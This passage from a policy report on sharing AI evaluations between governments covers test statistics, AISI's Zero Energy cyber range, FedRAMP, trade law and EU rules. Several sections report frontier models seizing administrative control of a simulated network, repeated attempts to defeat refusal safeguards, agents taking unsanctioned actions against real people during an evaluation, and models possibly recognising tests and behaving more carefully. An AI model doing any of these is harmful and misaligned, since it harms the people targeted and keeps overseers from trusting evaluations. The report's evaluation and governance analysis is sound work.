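A model that leaked in 1% of its replies would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The testers can therefore rule out leak rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 100,000 replies a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 leaks. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

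| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Leaks a day at 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true leak rate may be far lower, or zero. But the 300 runs do not support letting the model answer every taxpayer without human supervision and with access to everybody's files, unless the tax office would accept 1,000 leaks a day. If it would accept only ten a day, the testers would need 30,000 clean runs.

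The same result does support a pilot. The office could let the model draft 200 replies a day and have staff read each one before it goes out. At the highest plausible leak rate, staff would have to catch about two leaks a day. After 150 working days without a leak, the office would have 30,000 clean replies and a reason to relax the review requirement. It could also give the model only the file of the taxpayer who is asking. The model could then hardly leak anyone else's details, and the conditions of use would depend on the office's access controls instead of the model's failure rate.

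In the earlier benefits office example, no errors reached the database in 1,000 claims when clerks approved every change, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 150 spoiled records a week. When the model worked alone, it made 12 errors, which gives a plausible range of about 0.6% to 2.1%, or roughly 300 to 1,050 records a week. The ranges do not overlap, so the trial supports requiring clerks to approve changes, though it does not show that approval prevents all errors.

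All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the testers asked the tax model 30 questions ten times each, they may have learned little more than they would from 30 runs. The highest plausible leak rate would then be nearly 10%, or almost 10,000 leaks a day. Grading errors matter too. If a grading model misses one leak in four at random, the highest plausible rate after 300 clean runs rises only from 1% to 1.3%. But if it misses every leak in Telugu, doing more runs will not reveal them.

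Members could argue for a long time about how many runs are enough, since each one costs money. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are stable. This saves computing power, but members would still have to decide how many leaks a day they can accept.

### Safeguards and the wording of a condition

The drafters next have to judge how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once in 59% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may alert OpenAI, which applies stricter limits to accounts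 it considers risky. A ministry therefore can't judge the risk from the refusal rate alone.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that safeguards were improving and that its testers needed longer to find a general way around them. But every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. A cautious drafter of conditions would therefore not rely on the developer's safeguards alone if a failure would be serious.

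The recommendation to the tax office might read: "The office may use version 4.1 to draft replies if the developer's safeguards are on and the model can access only the file of the taxpayer concerned. Staff must read every reply before sending it. This advice lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, the office gives it new tools, or staff find a leak." The 300 runs justify the staff check, at least at first. The drafters base the six months and the list of triggers on their view of how fast models change and how much inconvenience the office will tolerate.

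### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's most prominent test of 2026, shows how these steps work with a far more dangerous ability. It simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The models started without a login on a machine connected to the network. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

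AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

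AISI had deliberately left a weakness for models to find in an easier test, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, but it left none in Zero Energy. There, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the joint exercise of 2025, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had brought almost no extra successes. Testers who kept the old limit would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra long before it finished and might have concluded that it could not complete the test.

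Most of AISI's caveats concern protections that a real company might have. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists them in detail:

- AISI switched off the models' own cyber safeguards, which remain on in the public versions.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
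- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.

AISI also misconfigured a router, and its own checks missed the error. As a result, the models could reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into. They started "from a position of assumed compromise", in the researchers' words quoted by Mathur. The test therefore showed what the models can do once they are inside a network, but gave much less evidence about whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

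Other features of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, and it expects that better tools or larger budgets would improve the results. It therefore treats its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. But that figure describes one network under one set of conditions. AISI could not learn how many British companies have networks that a model could break by repeating the test, because that also requires knowing what real networks look like.

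### From twelve runs to national advice

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that nobody should read the test results "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The results also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

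Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, and noted that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. He also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, since they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, so the result with safeguards off would then apply to models that ordinary attackers can use. These judgements are reasonable, but a different agency could reach different ones, and AISI's 23 successful runs would not show which agency was right.

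The NCSC then advised organisations to:

- treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date;
- remove unnecessary internet access;
- fix weaknesses within hours instead of days;
- monitor their systems continuously;
- replace or disconnect exposed old systems that they cannot update or watch;
- protect administrators' accounts and rehearse how they would recover from an attack.

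Zero Energy tested few of these measures. AISI did not compare a network where weaknesses are fixed in hours with one where fixes take days. The simulation had no old systems to disconnect and no security team whose monitoring might have stopped the models. Some evidence for monitoring comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had become much better at breaking in. A security team that watches its network may therefore still have a chance to catch Astra, provided the team reacts in time.

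Real attacks also support the advice. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks used known weaknesses, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations that fix known weaknesses quickly would be harder to hit with such attacks, whatever the result of Zero Energy. Haigh said that the advice was not new, only more urgent. So it is easy to accept, since a company that updates its software loses little if the test exaggerated the danger.

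A condition of use would be a greater burden on the user, and Zero Energy is less helpful for drafting one because the NCSC's advice is for organisations that might be attacked, whereas the benefits ministry wants to run such a model itself. The ministry planned to withhold write permission from the model's account. Zero Energy suggests that this may not be enough if the model can also run programs on the ministry's network, because the Astra models started without any login and still gained administrative control. The drafters might therefore recommend keeping the model on a separate network whose only route to the records database is through a clerk.

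An official could fairly reply that AISI had told its models to attack and had removed their safeguards, and that the ministry would do neither. The drafters would then need evidence of how models behave without such instructions, and AISI has disclosed some. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that after other incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called in August for "strong safeguards" and "real-time oversight" in the development and use of AI. But incidents in cyber tests do not show how often a model that processes benefit claims would fail. One drafter could reasonably insist on a separate network, while another might accept continuous monitoring because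 it is cheaper.

The members could reduce such disputes by deciding before a test which results will lead to which conditions. OpenAI does something similar for its own releases. It classes a model's cyber ability as critical if, for example, the model can carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Zero Energy comes close to that description. Yet Irregular had earlier concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators tested different targets, so both may be right. A shared body that used "hardened" in a condition would have to define it before testing, or its members would argue about the definition afterward.

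### When the model changes or recognises the test

Critics of such assessments can point out that a developer may replace a model before anyone has acted on the advice, and the Zero Energy results support them. OpenAI's July 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. An organisation that had relied on Sol's failure would have been wrong within months. The tax office's pilot would take thirty weeks to collect its 30,000 clean replies, and by then the developer might have stopped offering the model.

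Drafters can make a condition of use lapse when the model's version changes, but they then need to identify the version precisely. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities when run by two different providers, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. Evaluators should therefore record the provider and settings along with the model's name. A ministry would also need a contract clause requiring its supplier to announce changes.

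Permissions that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous need short expiry dates, because the next model may be able to do it. If a model does have a dangerous ability, its successors probably will too, so a ban on unattended access could stay in place until somebody shows that a newer model is safer. Under such a ban, the ministry may keep paying clerks to check a model that no longer makes the old mistakes.

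Drafters can use the speed of progress as a rough guide when setting expiry dates. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was at first doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in less than five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If it doubled every five months, it would grow more than twofold in six months and more than fivefold in a year. At that rate, a twelve-month permission based on limits on what a model can do would be hard to defend. Accuracy in handling benefit claims may change more slowly, so conditions need not all expire on the same schedule.

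Retesting costs little once the test exists. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the typical price per run. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days of access can therefore be enough when the test is ready. Replacing a test that has become too easy is expensive. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models now solve it every time, so evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of them is stronger. A shared body would therefore need a permanent team to build new tests, even in months when no developer released a model.

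A model that recognises a test causes a different problem. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without showing it in its output, and nobody yet has an established way to measure that. More realistic tasks and tools can make recognition less likely, as the third joint exercise suggested.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, some findings are weakened more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra had to find a way through Zero Energy's defences whether or not it knew it was in a test, so the break-in is good evidence of its ability but weak evidence of what it would choose to do in a real company. The tax office's clean result is more vulnerable, because a model that recognised the 300 queries as a test might take care not to leak information, then be less careful with real taxpayers. Running 30,000 queries would not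 help if the model recognised those too.

Monitoring in use avoids this problem because the model is answering real taxpayers rather than test questions. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 replies each day, they would find about ten leaks on the first day at a leak rate of 1%. At 0.01%, they would find about one every ten days, by which time the model would have sent out about 100. The tax office might accept that if it could warn the people affected and suspend the model. The body would also need the logs, or at least a count of the leaks.

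Some harms happen too quickly for such a correction. If a model with access to a power company's network caused a blackout, the first log entry might come too late. OpenAI's precautions for Astra include monitoring complete runs, including the model's written reasoning, which could catch some attacks before they succeed. But a drafter who cannot tell how often monitoring would catch them in time should limit what the model can reach, and use monitoring results only to decide whether to relax that limit later.

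## How law and procurement give a recommendation force

An official who decides whether a model may change benefit records might follow a shared body's advice because she trusts the testers. She has good reason to trust them if their earlier warnings proved right and they publish their methods, particularly when she has no tests of her own. She may also follow the advice to avoid blame, since she would have to explain herself if she ignored it and claimants' payments stopped.

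Some international bodies rely on this kind of authority alone. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews institutional models that researchers have proposed for AI, including the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". However, the review cites a critic's point that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. AISI opened only in 2023, and a new shared body would have no record. The new body would also tell its members how to use a model, while the IPCC avoids prescribing climate policy. It would therefore need more trust than the IPCC, with less history behind it.

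Trust in the testers matters least when their advice is expensive to follow. If clerks must approve 50,000 changes a week and each approval takes 30 seconds, the benefits offices need about 417 hours of clerks' time a week, or 12 full-time staff. A manager with too few clerks will look for a way to avoid the condition, however much she trusts the testers. Legal mechanisms change what she or her ministry must do to avoid it.

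| Legal device | Who has to act | What the ministry must do to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain | The legislature or cabinet creates the duty | Publish its reasons |
| Purchasing rule | The finance ministry or purchasing office writes the condition into contracts | Get an exemption, or buy outside the rule and risk discovery |
| Presumption of adequacy | The legislature gives the shared assessment legal weight | Show why it needs more than the assessment covers |
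| Presumption in a trade treaty | Governments ratify the treaty | Defend its stricter rule with a risk assessment |
| Mutual recognition | Governments sign an arrangement | Invoke an exception, such as national security |
| Trade restriction | Several governments change their import or export rules | Accept losing trade with them |

The two presumptions restrain a government that wants to impose stricter requirements than those in the shared assessment, but they do little to restrain one that wants looser requirements. The second case is more worrying for a body that recommends limits on AI.

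### FedRAMP and the presumption of adequacy

US government agencies rent much of their software and computing power from cloud providers. In 2011 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up FedRAMP, a programme that lets agencies share one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each repeating the work.

*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the procedure. Typically, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it and hires an independent assessor, who tests the service's security controls and writes a report. The agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. FedRAMP's office then checks the documents and lists the service, so that other agencies can start from the same documents. Because the provider hires the assessor, there is a conflict of interest, which Koivula and Tlaie designed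 their assessment fund to avoid, although FedRAMP sets criteria for accrediting assessors.

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for the agency's own authorisation. The agency's head can still ask for more if she finds a "demonstrable need for additional security requirements". An agency that finds the package wholly or substantially deficient must document its reasons. Each agency issues its own authorisation and remains responsible for complying with federal information-security law. Under a similar rule for AI, the benefits ministry would start from the shared report on the model, but could order a further test of how the model handles disability claims if the report left a real gap.

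How easily an agency can refuse depends on what counts as a demonstrable need, which the section does not define. A draft that FedRAMP (2026) published on 4 May would have barred agencies from adding security requirements without a demonstrable need. The final rule, which FedRAMP launched on 24 June, bars them from demanding additional information or materials unless the agency's head or a delegate determines that such a need exists and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask for clarification. The duty to notify could also improve later assessments, because if twenty agencies ask for the same missing document, assessors should probably collect it from the start.

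An earlier GAO study found that 24 large agencies increased their authorisations under the programme from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. By April 2023 they had 1,478. GAO's figures combine agencies that sponsored a service with agencies that reused an existing assessment, so the share of reuses can only be estimated. FedRAMP had 300 authorised services in April 2023. If each had at most one sponsor, at least 1,178 of the 1,478 authorisations, or about 80%, were reuses.

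Nearly all of this growth came before the presumption became law, so the presumption cannot have caused it. OMB had ordered agencies to use FedRAMP in 2011, and they were moving to cloud services anyway. Ministries could likewise widely reuse a shared AI body's assessments without a presumption, if their governments required them to consult the body and they wanted the models.

Other counts of reuse are higher and harder to interpret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FedRAMP Authorization Act* put the total at more than 2,700 for 239 authorised providers by the end of fiscal 2021. GovForum reported a later figure of 4,607 from Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director. In May 2026 FedRAMP's public marketplace showed 83 authorisations but 1,158 reuses for Amazon's government cloud alone. FedRAMP evidently counts more than agency authorisations as reuse, and may include other cloud products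 that run on Amazon's.

Reuse in the marketplace is also very uneven. Okta's login service had 656 reuses and Google Workspace 606, while many specialised products had none. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government had one authorisation each and no reuses, and xAI's Grok for Government had neither. These AI products may have been too new. In any case, a FedRAMP assessment covers the security of the service, such as how well it protects an agency's data, so the benefits ministry could not learn from it how often the model overwrites the wrong field.

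Agencies also bypassed the programme, although OMB required them to use it. In the 2019 study, 15 of the 24 agencies reported that they did not always use FedRAMP. In late 2022, nine of the 23 agencies in OMB's data reported using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs said that some services met special needs or had been in use since before the programme began. GAO partly blamed OMB for not adequately monitoring compliance. These agencies all answer to one president, whereas the members of a shared body would be separate governments. The body could expect even more of them to bypass it, and it would find out less often.

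FedRAMP has had a clearer effect on suppliers. Eight cloud providers estimated that they had spent a total of $12.4 million on authorisations, with each spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million. They presumably thought access to federal customers was worth the money. Sponsoring agencies mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 per service, and providers had trouble finding an agency willing to be the first to sponsor them. A jointly funded AI body would avoid that problem, because its members would already have paid for the first assessment.

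Sharing an assessment also spreads its faults. ProPublica revealed that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for government, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. For years Microsoft had been unable to provide encryption documents that federal reviewers wanted. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's finding that the authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies. Agencies had to presume that the assessment was adequate even though the reviewers had doubted it. A careful agency could cite the notice as its demonstrable need, but a busy one might see only that the product was authorised.

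AI assessments could invite the same mistake. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurances that a system is safe, and so cannot serve as certification. If a legislature told ministries to presume such an evaluation adequate, officials might treat it as a safety certificate, even though the testers had declined to give one. The legislature could reduce this risk by limiting the presumption to the evaluation's factual findings. Ministries would then accept without retesting that, say, a model made 12 errors in 1,000 unattended runs, but would decide for themselves whether that was too many.

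Congress limited its own version. According to FedRAMP, the programme covers only services that process unclassified information, and the law expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. A presumption also wouldn't stop the benefits ministry from giving a model unattended access against the testers' advice. To prevent that, the government would need something like OMB's order to use the programme, and someone to check that ministries obeyed it.

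### Food standards and the beef-hormones dispute

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by the UN's food and health agencies, has written food standards since the 1960s, including limits on veterinary drug residues in meat. Most of the world's governments are members, and for about thirty years they faced few consequences for ignoring a standard.

In 1995 the World Trade Organization's food safety agreement, the SPS Agreement, gave Codex standards legal weight without giving Codex new powers. Under Article 3.2, a national food rule that conforms to a Codex standard counts as necessary to protect health, and WTO judges presume that it complies with the agreement. Article 3.3 allows a government to set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, and Article 5 requires it to base the rule on a risk assessment. A government therefore faces little risk of a complaint if it copies the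 Codex limit, but it may have to defend a stricter rule in a trade dispute.

The new legal weight soon made drafting more contentious. Codex usually works by consensus, but in July 1995 its members voted on standards for hormones that American farmers used to make cattle grow faster. The standards passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. A shared AI body could expect similar fights. Once a recommendation can help a government win a trade case, members will send trade lawyers as well as engineers to the drafting meetings.

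The European Community banned imports of hormone-treated beef in 1989. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996, when Codex standards covered five of the six hormones in dispute. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe could aim for more protection than Codex offered, and that departing from the standard did not by itself put the burden of proof on Europe. Europe still lost because the studies it relied on were too general and did not assess the risk from hormone residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth.

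Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by blocking up to $116.8 million of trade a year, and Canada up to C$11.3 million. The US imposed 100% duties on European foods, including Roquefort cheese. The American sanctions amounted to about 31 cents a year for each of the EU's roughly 375 million people, but the cost fell on cheese makers and other exporters who had nothing to do with hormones. Under a 2009 settlement, Europe let in more hormone-free beef and the US withdrew its duties in stages, but the ban on hormone-treated beef remains.

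A rich member can therefore refuse a shared standard for decades if its voters care enough and it can withstand the sanctions, while a country that depends on one export crop might have to comply within a year. Poorer countries also find it harder to pay for the risk assessment that would justify a stricter rule, so they have more reason to adopt the Codex limit whether or not it suits them.

Governments could not easily give an AI body's recommendations the same weight. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade contains a similar presumption for product rules that follow international standards. But a standards body is international under that agreement only if all WTO members can join, so a club of eight governments would not qualify. The agreement also covers only goods, and a model that a ministry uses over the internet may legally be a service. Even if the presumption applied,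 it would mainly protect developers from governments that wanted stricter conditions. Similarly, the food agreement gives other countries little reason to challenge a government for allowing too much hormone residue in its own meat.

### Mutual recognition under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are a method for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests a product, and a national certification body checks the work and issues a certificate. About 30 governments have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer can have a product certified in Germany and use the certificate in Japan. Some members accept certificates without issuing any, so a country can benefit without having its own testing scheme.

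The arrangement used to cover the first four of the method's seven levels of assurance. Since a revision in 2014, members have had to recognise certificates only up to level two, unless the laboratory tested the product against a profile that the members had written together for that type of product. Higher levels depend more on the laboratory's judgement, which a foreign agency can't easily check, but a shared profile specifies what every laboratory has to test.

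Members can also decline a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their own laws, and the arrangement lets them do so for products that protect classified information. That exception covers many of the buyers who care most about security. Recognizing a certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the product. The US scheme lists products for national-security systems only if they meet profiles it has approved, so a product with a valid foreign certificate can still be left off the US list.

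For AI, this record suggests that governments should begin mutual recognition with tests that follow a shared procedure. Institutes could fairly soon accept one another's results on a fixed set of 3,000 benefit claims if they agreed on the grading, model version and settings. They would find it harder to accept a foreign team's opinion that a model's safeguards are strong enough, because that opinion depends on the team's skill and how long it spent testing. Yet a ministry that wants to use a powerful model may need that opinion most. Common Criteria certificates also apply to only one version of a product, so they suit smart cards better than frontier models, which are updated more often.

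### Where a joint assessment could count in AI law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from developers. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if those are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code.

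Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which should be enough to make most developers hand over a model for testing.

The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it could choose a joint body's staff if they were independent of developers and had the right skills. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, and its members could draw on the joint body's findings. In both cases, the EU authorities would choose whether to use the joint body's work. EU countries have accepted a duty to consider joint assessments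 of medicines, but the EU AI Act contains no equivalent duty for AI models.

The Act allows mutual recognition in one area, high-risk AI systems. Under Article 39, testing organisations from a country that has an agreement with the EU can assess these systems for the European market. They include systems that decide who gets public benefits, but not the general-purpose models inside them. An agreement with Canada, for example, could let a Canadian organisation check a benefits claims system where the Act requires an outside assessment. A joint body of eight governments would fit this article less well, because it would not clearly belong to any one country.

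Standards could also give the joint body's test methods legal effect. A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If European standards organisations adopted the body's methods, developers everywhere would have a reason to use them. But those organisations work slowly, and they could adopt only the body's methods, not its advice on a particular model.

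The Commission can take one of its strictest measures, demanding that a developer reduce a systemic risk, only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do so. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe. A joint body's findings would be useful under either rule, but an inconclusive test would leave a model on the market if the Commission had to prove danger and delay its release if the developer had to prove safety.

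All these powers apply to developers, whereas the benefits ministry is a user. The Act will apply to the ministry when the rules for high-risk systems take effect, because those rules require users to follow the supplier's instructions. If the company that sells the claims system copied the joint body's condition into its instructions, the ministry would have a legal duty to keep clerks in charge of changes. The joint body would then depend on the supplier to pass on its advice, and a supplier that wanted to sell a fully automatic system might leave the condition out.

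California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not limit developers to American evaluators, so a developer could name a foreign or joint body. It could also report that it had used no outside evaluators for a model.

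California's law allows the state to defer to another authority, but only on reports of serious incidents. The state can designate a federal law, rule or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the federal version is at least as strict. Legislators could use the same approach for a joint body's assessments, though they would have to name the body or set conditions for accepting its work.

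A state that makes audits compulsory faces a similar choice when it defines an auditor. If it licenses auditors individually, a joint body would have to apply in each state and accept that state's supervision, which its member governments might refuse. If the law requires only independence and technical skill, the body could qualify from the start. Even if it qualified, its assessment of the model would cover only part of a typical audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan.

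### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to enforce standards against governments as well as companies. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) that had adopted agreed rules for AI and were enforcing them. National regulators would supervise individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other materials for AI to those jurisdictions.

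The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from those that fail. This saves work because auditors can examine one regulator instead of every aircraft. It would work less well for AI if national regulators lacked the skill to test models, as most do now. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and colleagues suggested covering models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk is ten times higher, so a certified country would have to supervise more models than the EU's strictest rules cover.

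Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar plan in which an International AI Agency would certify national rules, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that exporters could control chips more easily than nuclear materials. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The governments that host those companies could therefore enforce a ban with few partners. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much weaker if developers could make powerful models with less computing power or train them across many scattered sites.

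Critics of trade enforcement can object that a small market cannot exclude a major supplier. Suppose a country with 0.5% of world income banned goods made with uncertified AI, and the United States had no certificate. The country would have to give up American software, and perhaps soon medicines and machines designed with American models, while American suppliers would lose about 0.5% of their market. The country's customs officers would also struggle to identify the banned goods, because a spreadsheet program shows no trace of the model that helped write it.

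The objection applies strongly to a small country acting alone, but less to a large market or a broad coalition. Maas and Villalobos discuss the "Brussels effect", in which companies or governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is so large. If the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain all required certification, a developer could hardly ignore their customers. Chip controls can also give a small country far more power than its income suggests, if it hosts an essential chip supplier. But the United States has many of the leading AI developers and chip designers, so a chip ban would work best against countries that matter less to AI safety.

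Trade enforcement would also change what a shared body's members had agreed to. A government can join an advisory body knowing that its welfare ministry may still reject a recommendation. If the whole country could lose its certificate over a rejection, the recommendation would become an order, and the government would contest its wording or stay out. Scholefield and colleagues accept that kind of authority in their proposed treaty, under which a network of AI institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. For a body that advises on benefit claims, governments could make certification depend on narrower duties, such as giving testers access and reporting serious incidents, and let each ministry decide which conditions of use to adopt.

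## How governments have treated shared assessments in medicine and telecoms

Governments may follow a shared assessment most of the time even when they keep the final decision, and medicine and telecoms offer some evidence of how often they do. European states share assessments of new medicines. Small countries rely on reviews by a Caribbean office or by the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2021 most EU members suspended a COVID-19 vaccine that their common regulator had approved. Since 2020 the EU has also advised its members to restrict risky suppliers of 5G mobile networks. Some of the available figures count registrations and others count laws or suspensions, so they can't be compared directly.

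### Joint assessments of new medicines in Europe

A new medicine usually needs two decisions before European patients get it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) examines whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the European Commission then allows the company to sell it throughout the EU. Each member state separately decides whether its health service or public insurer will pay for it. To inform that decision, a national agency compares the medicine with existing treatments, a process called health technology assessment (HTA). If agencies in all 27 countries study the same trials, they duplicate much of the work.

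From the 2000s until 2021, many of these agencies shared work through a voluntary network, EUnetHTA, which they and the EU funded. Its reports compared a medicine's effects and safety with those of other treatments but did not recommend that any country pay for it. An equivalent report from an AI body would give findings about a model without setting conditions for its use.

According to *European Collaboration in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)*, an agency could adopt a report by using it unchanged, translating only the summary, or adding local information on law, patient numbers and reimbursement. This makes adoption hard to count, since an agency that uses only the summary and one that translates the whole report have both reused it. National uptake became a main goal of the network's third phase.

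*Collaborative models for increasing efficiency of early drug assessment* provides some early evidence from an Austrian institute that assesses new cancer drugs. Only one of EUnetHTA's first four assessments of medicines concerned a cancer drug, but by adding local information to it, the institute produced a national report faster and with less effort. The institute also sent other agencies 11 invitations to write reports jointly, which led to 15 collaborations with six institutes. These collaborations caused delays at first and saved time only once the partners knew each other's procedures and trusted each other, so a new AI body should not promise its members large savings in the first year.

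An agency can also trust a joint report and still need further analysis. Kisser, Knieriemen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards compatibility of EUnetHTA JCA methodology and German HTA*, compared the European and German assessments of every medicine that went through both between January 2016 and June 2020, to see whether the German committee that rates a medicine's added benefit could work from the European report. Several of them worked for drug companies or their trade association, which would rather answer one set of questions than two, but the difficulty is real. If the committee has to compare a new medicine with drug A and the European report compares it with drug B, the committee needs a further analysis even if it accepts every number in the report.

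National health technology assessment (HTA) agencies often do not make the final decision. *Challenges and reforms in Spain's health technology assessment system* cites a study of 63 HTA systems in 32 countries, which found that more than half were advisory and that most of their conclusions were not legally binding. A national agency may therefore accept a European report's conclusions while the ministry or insurer does not.

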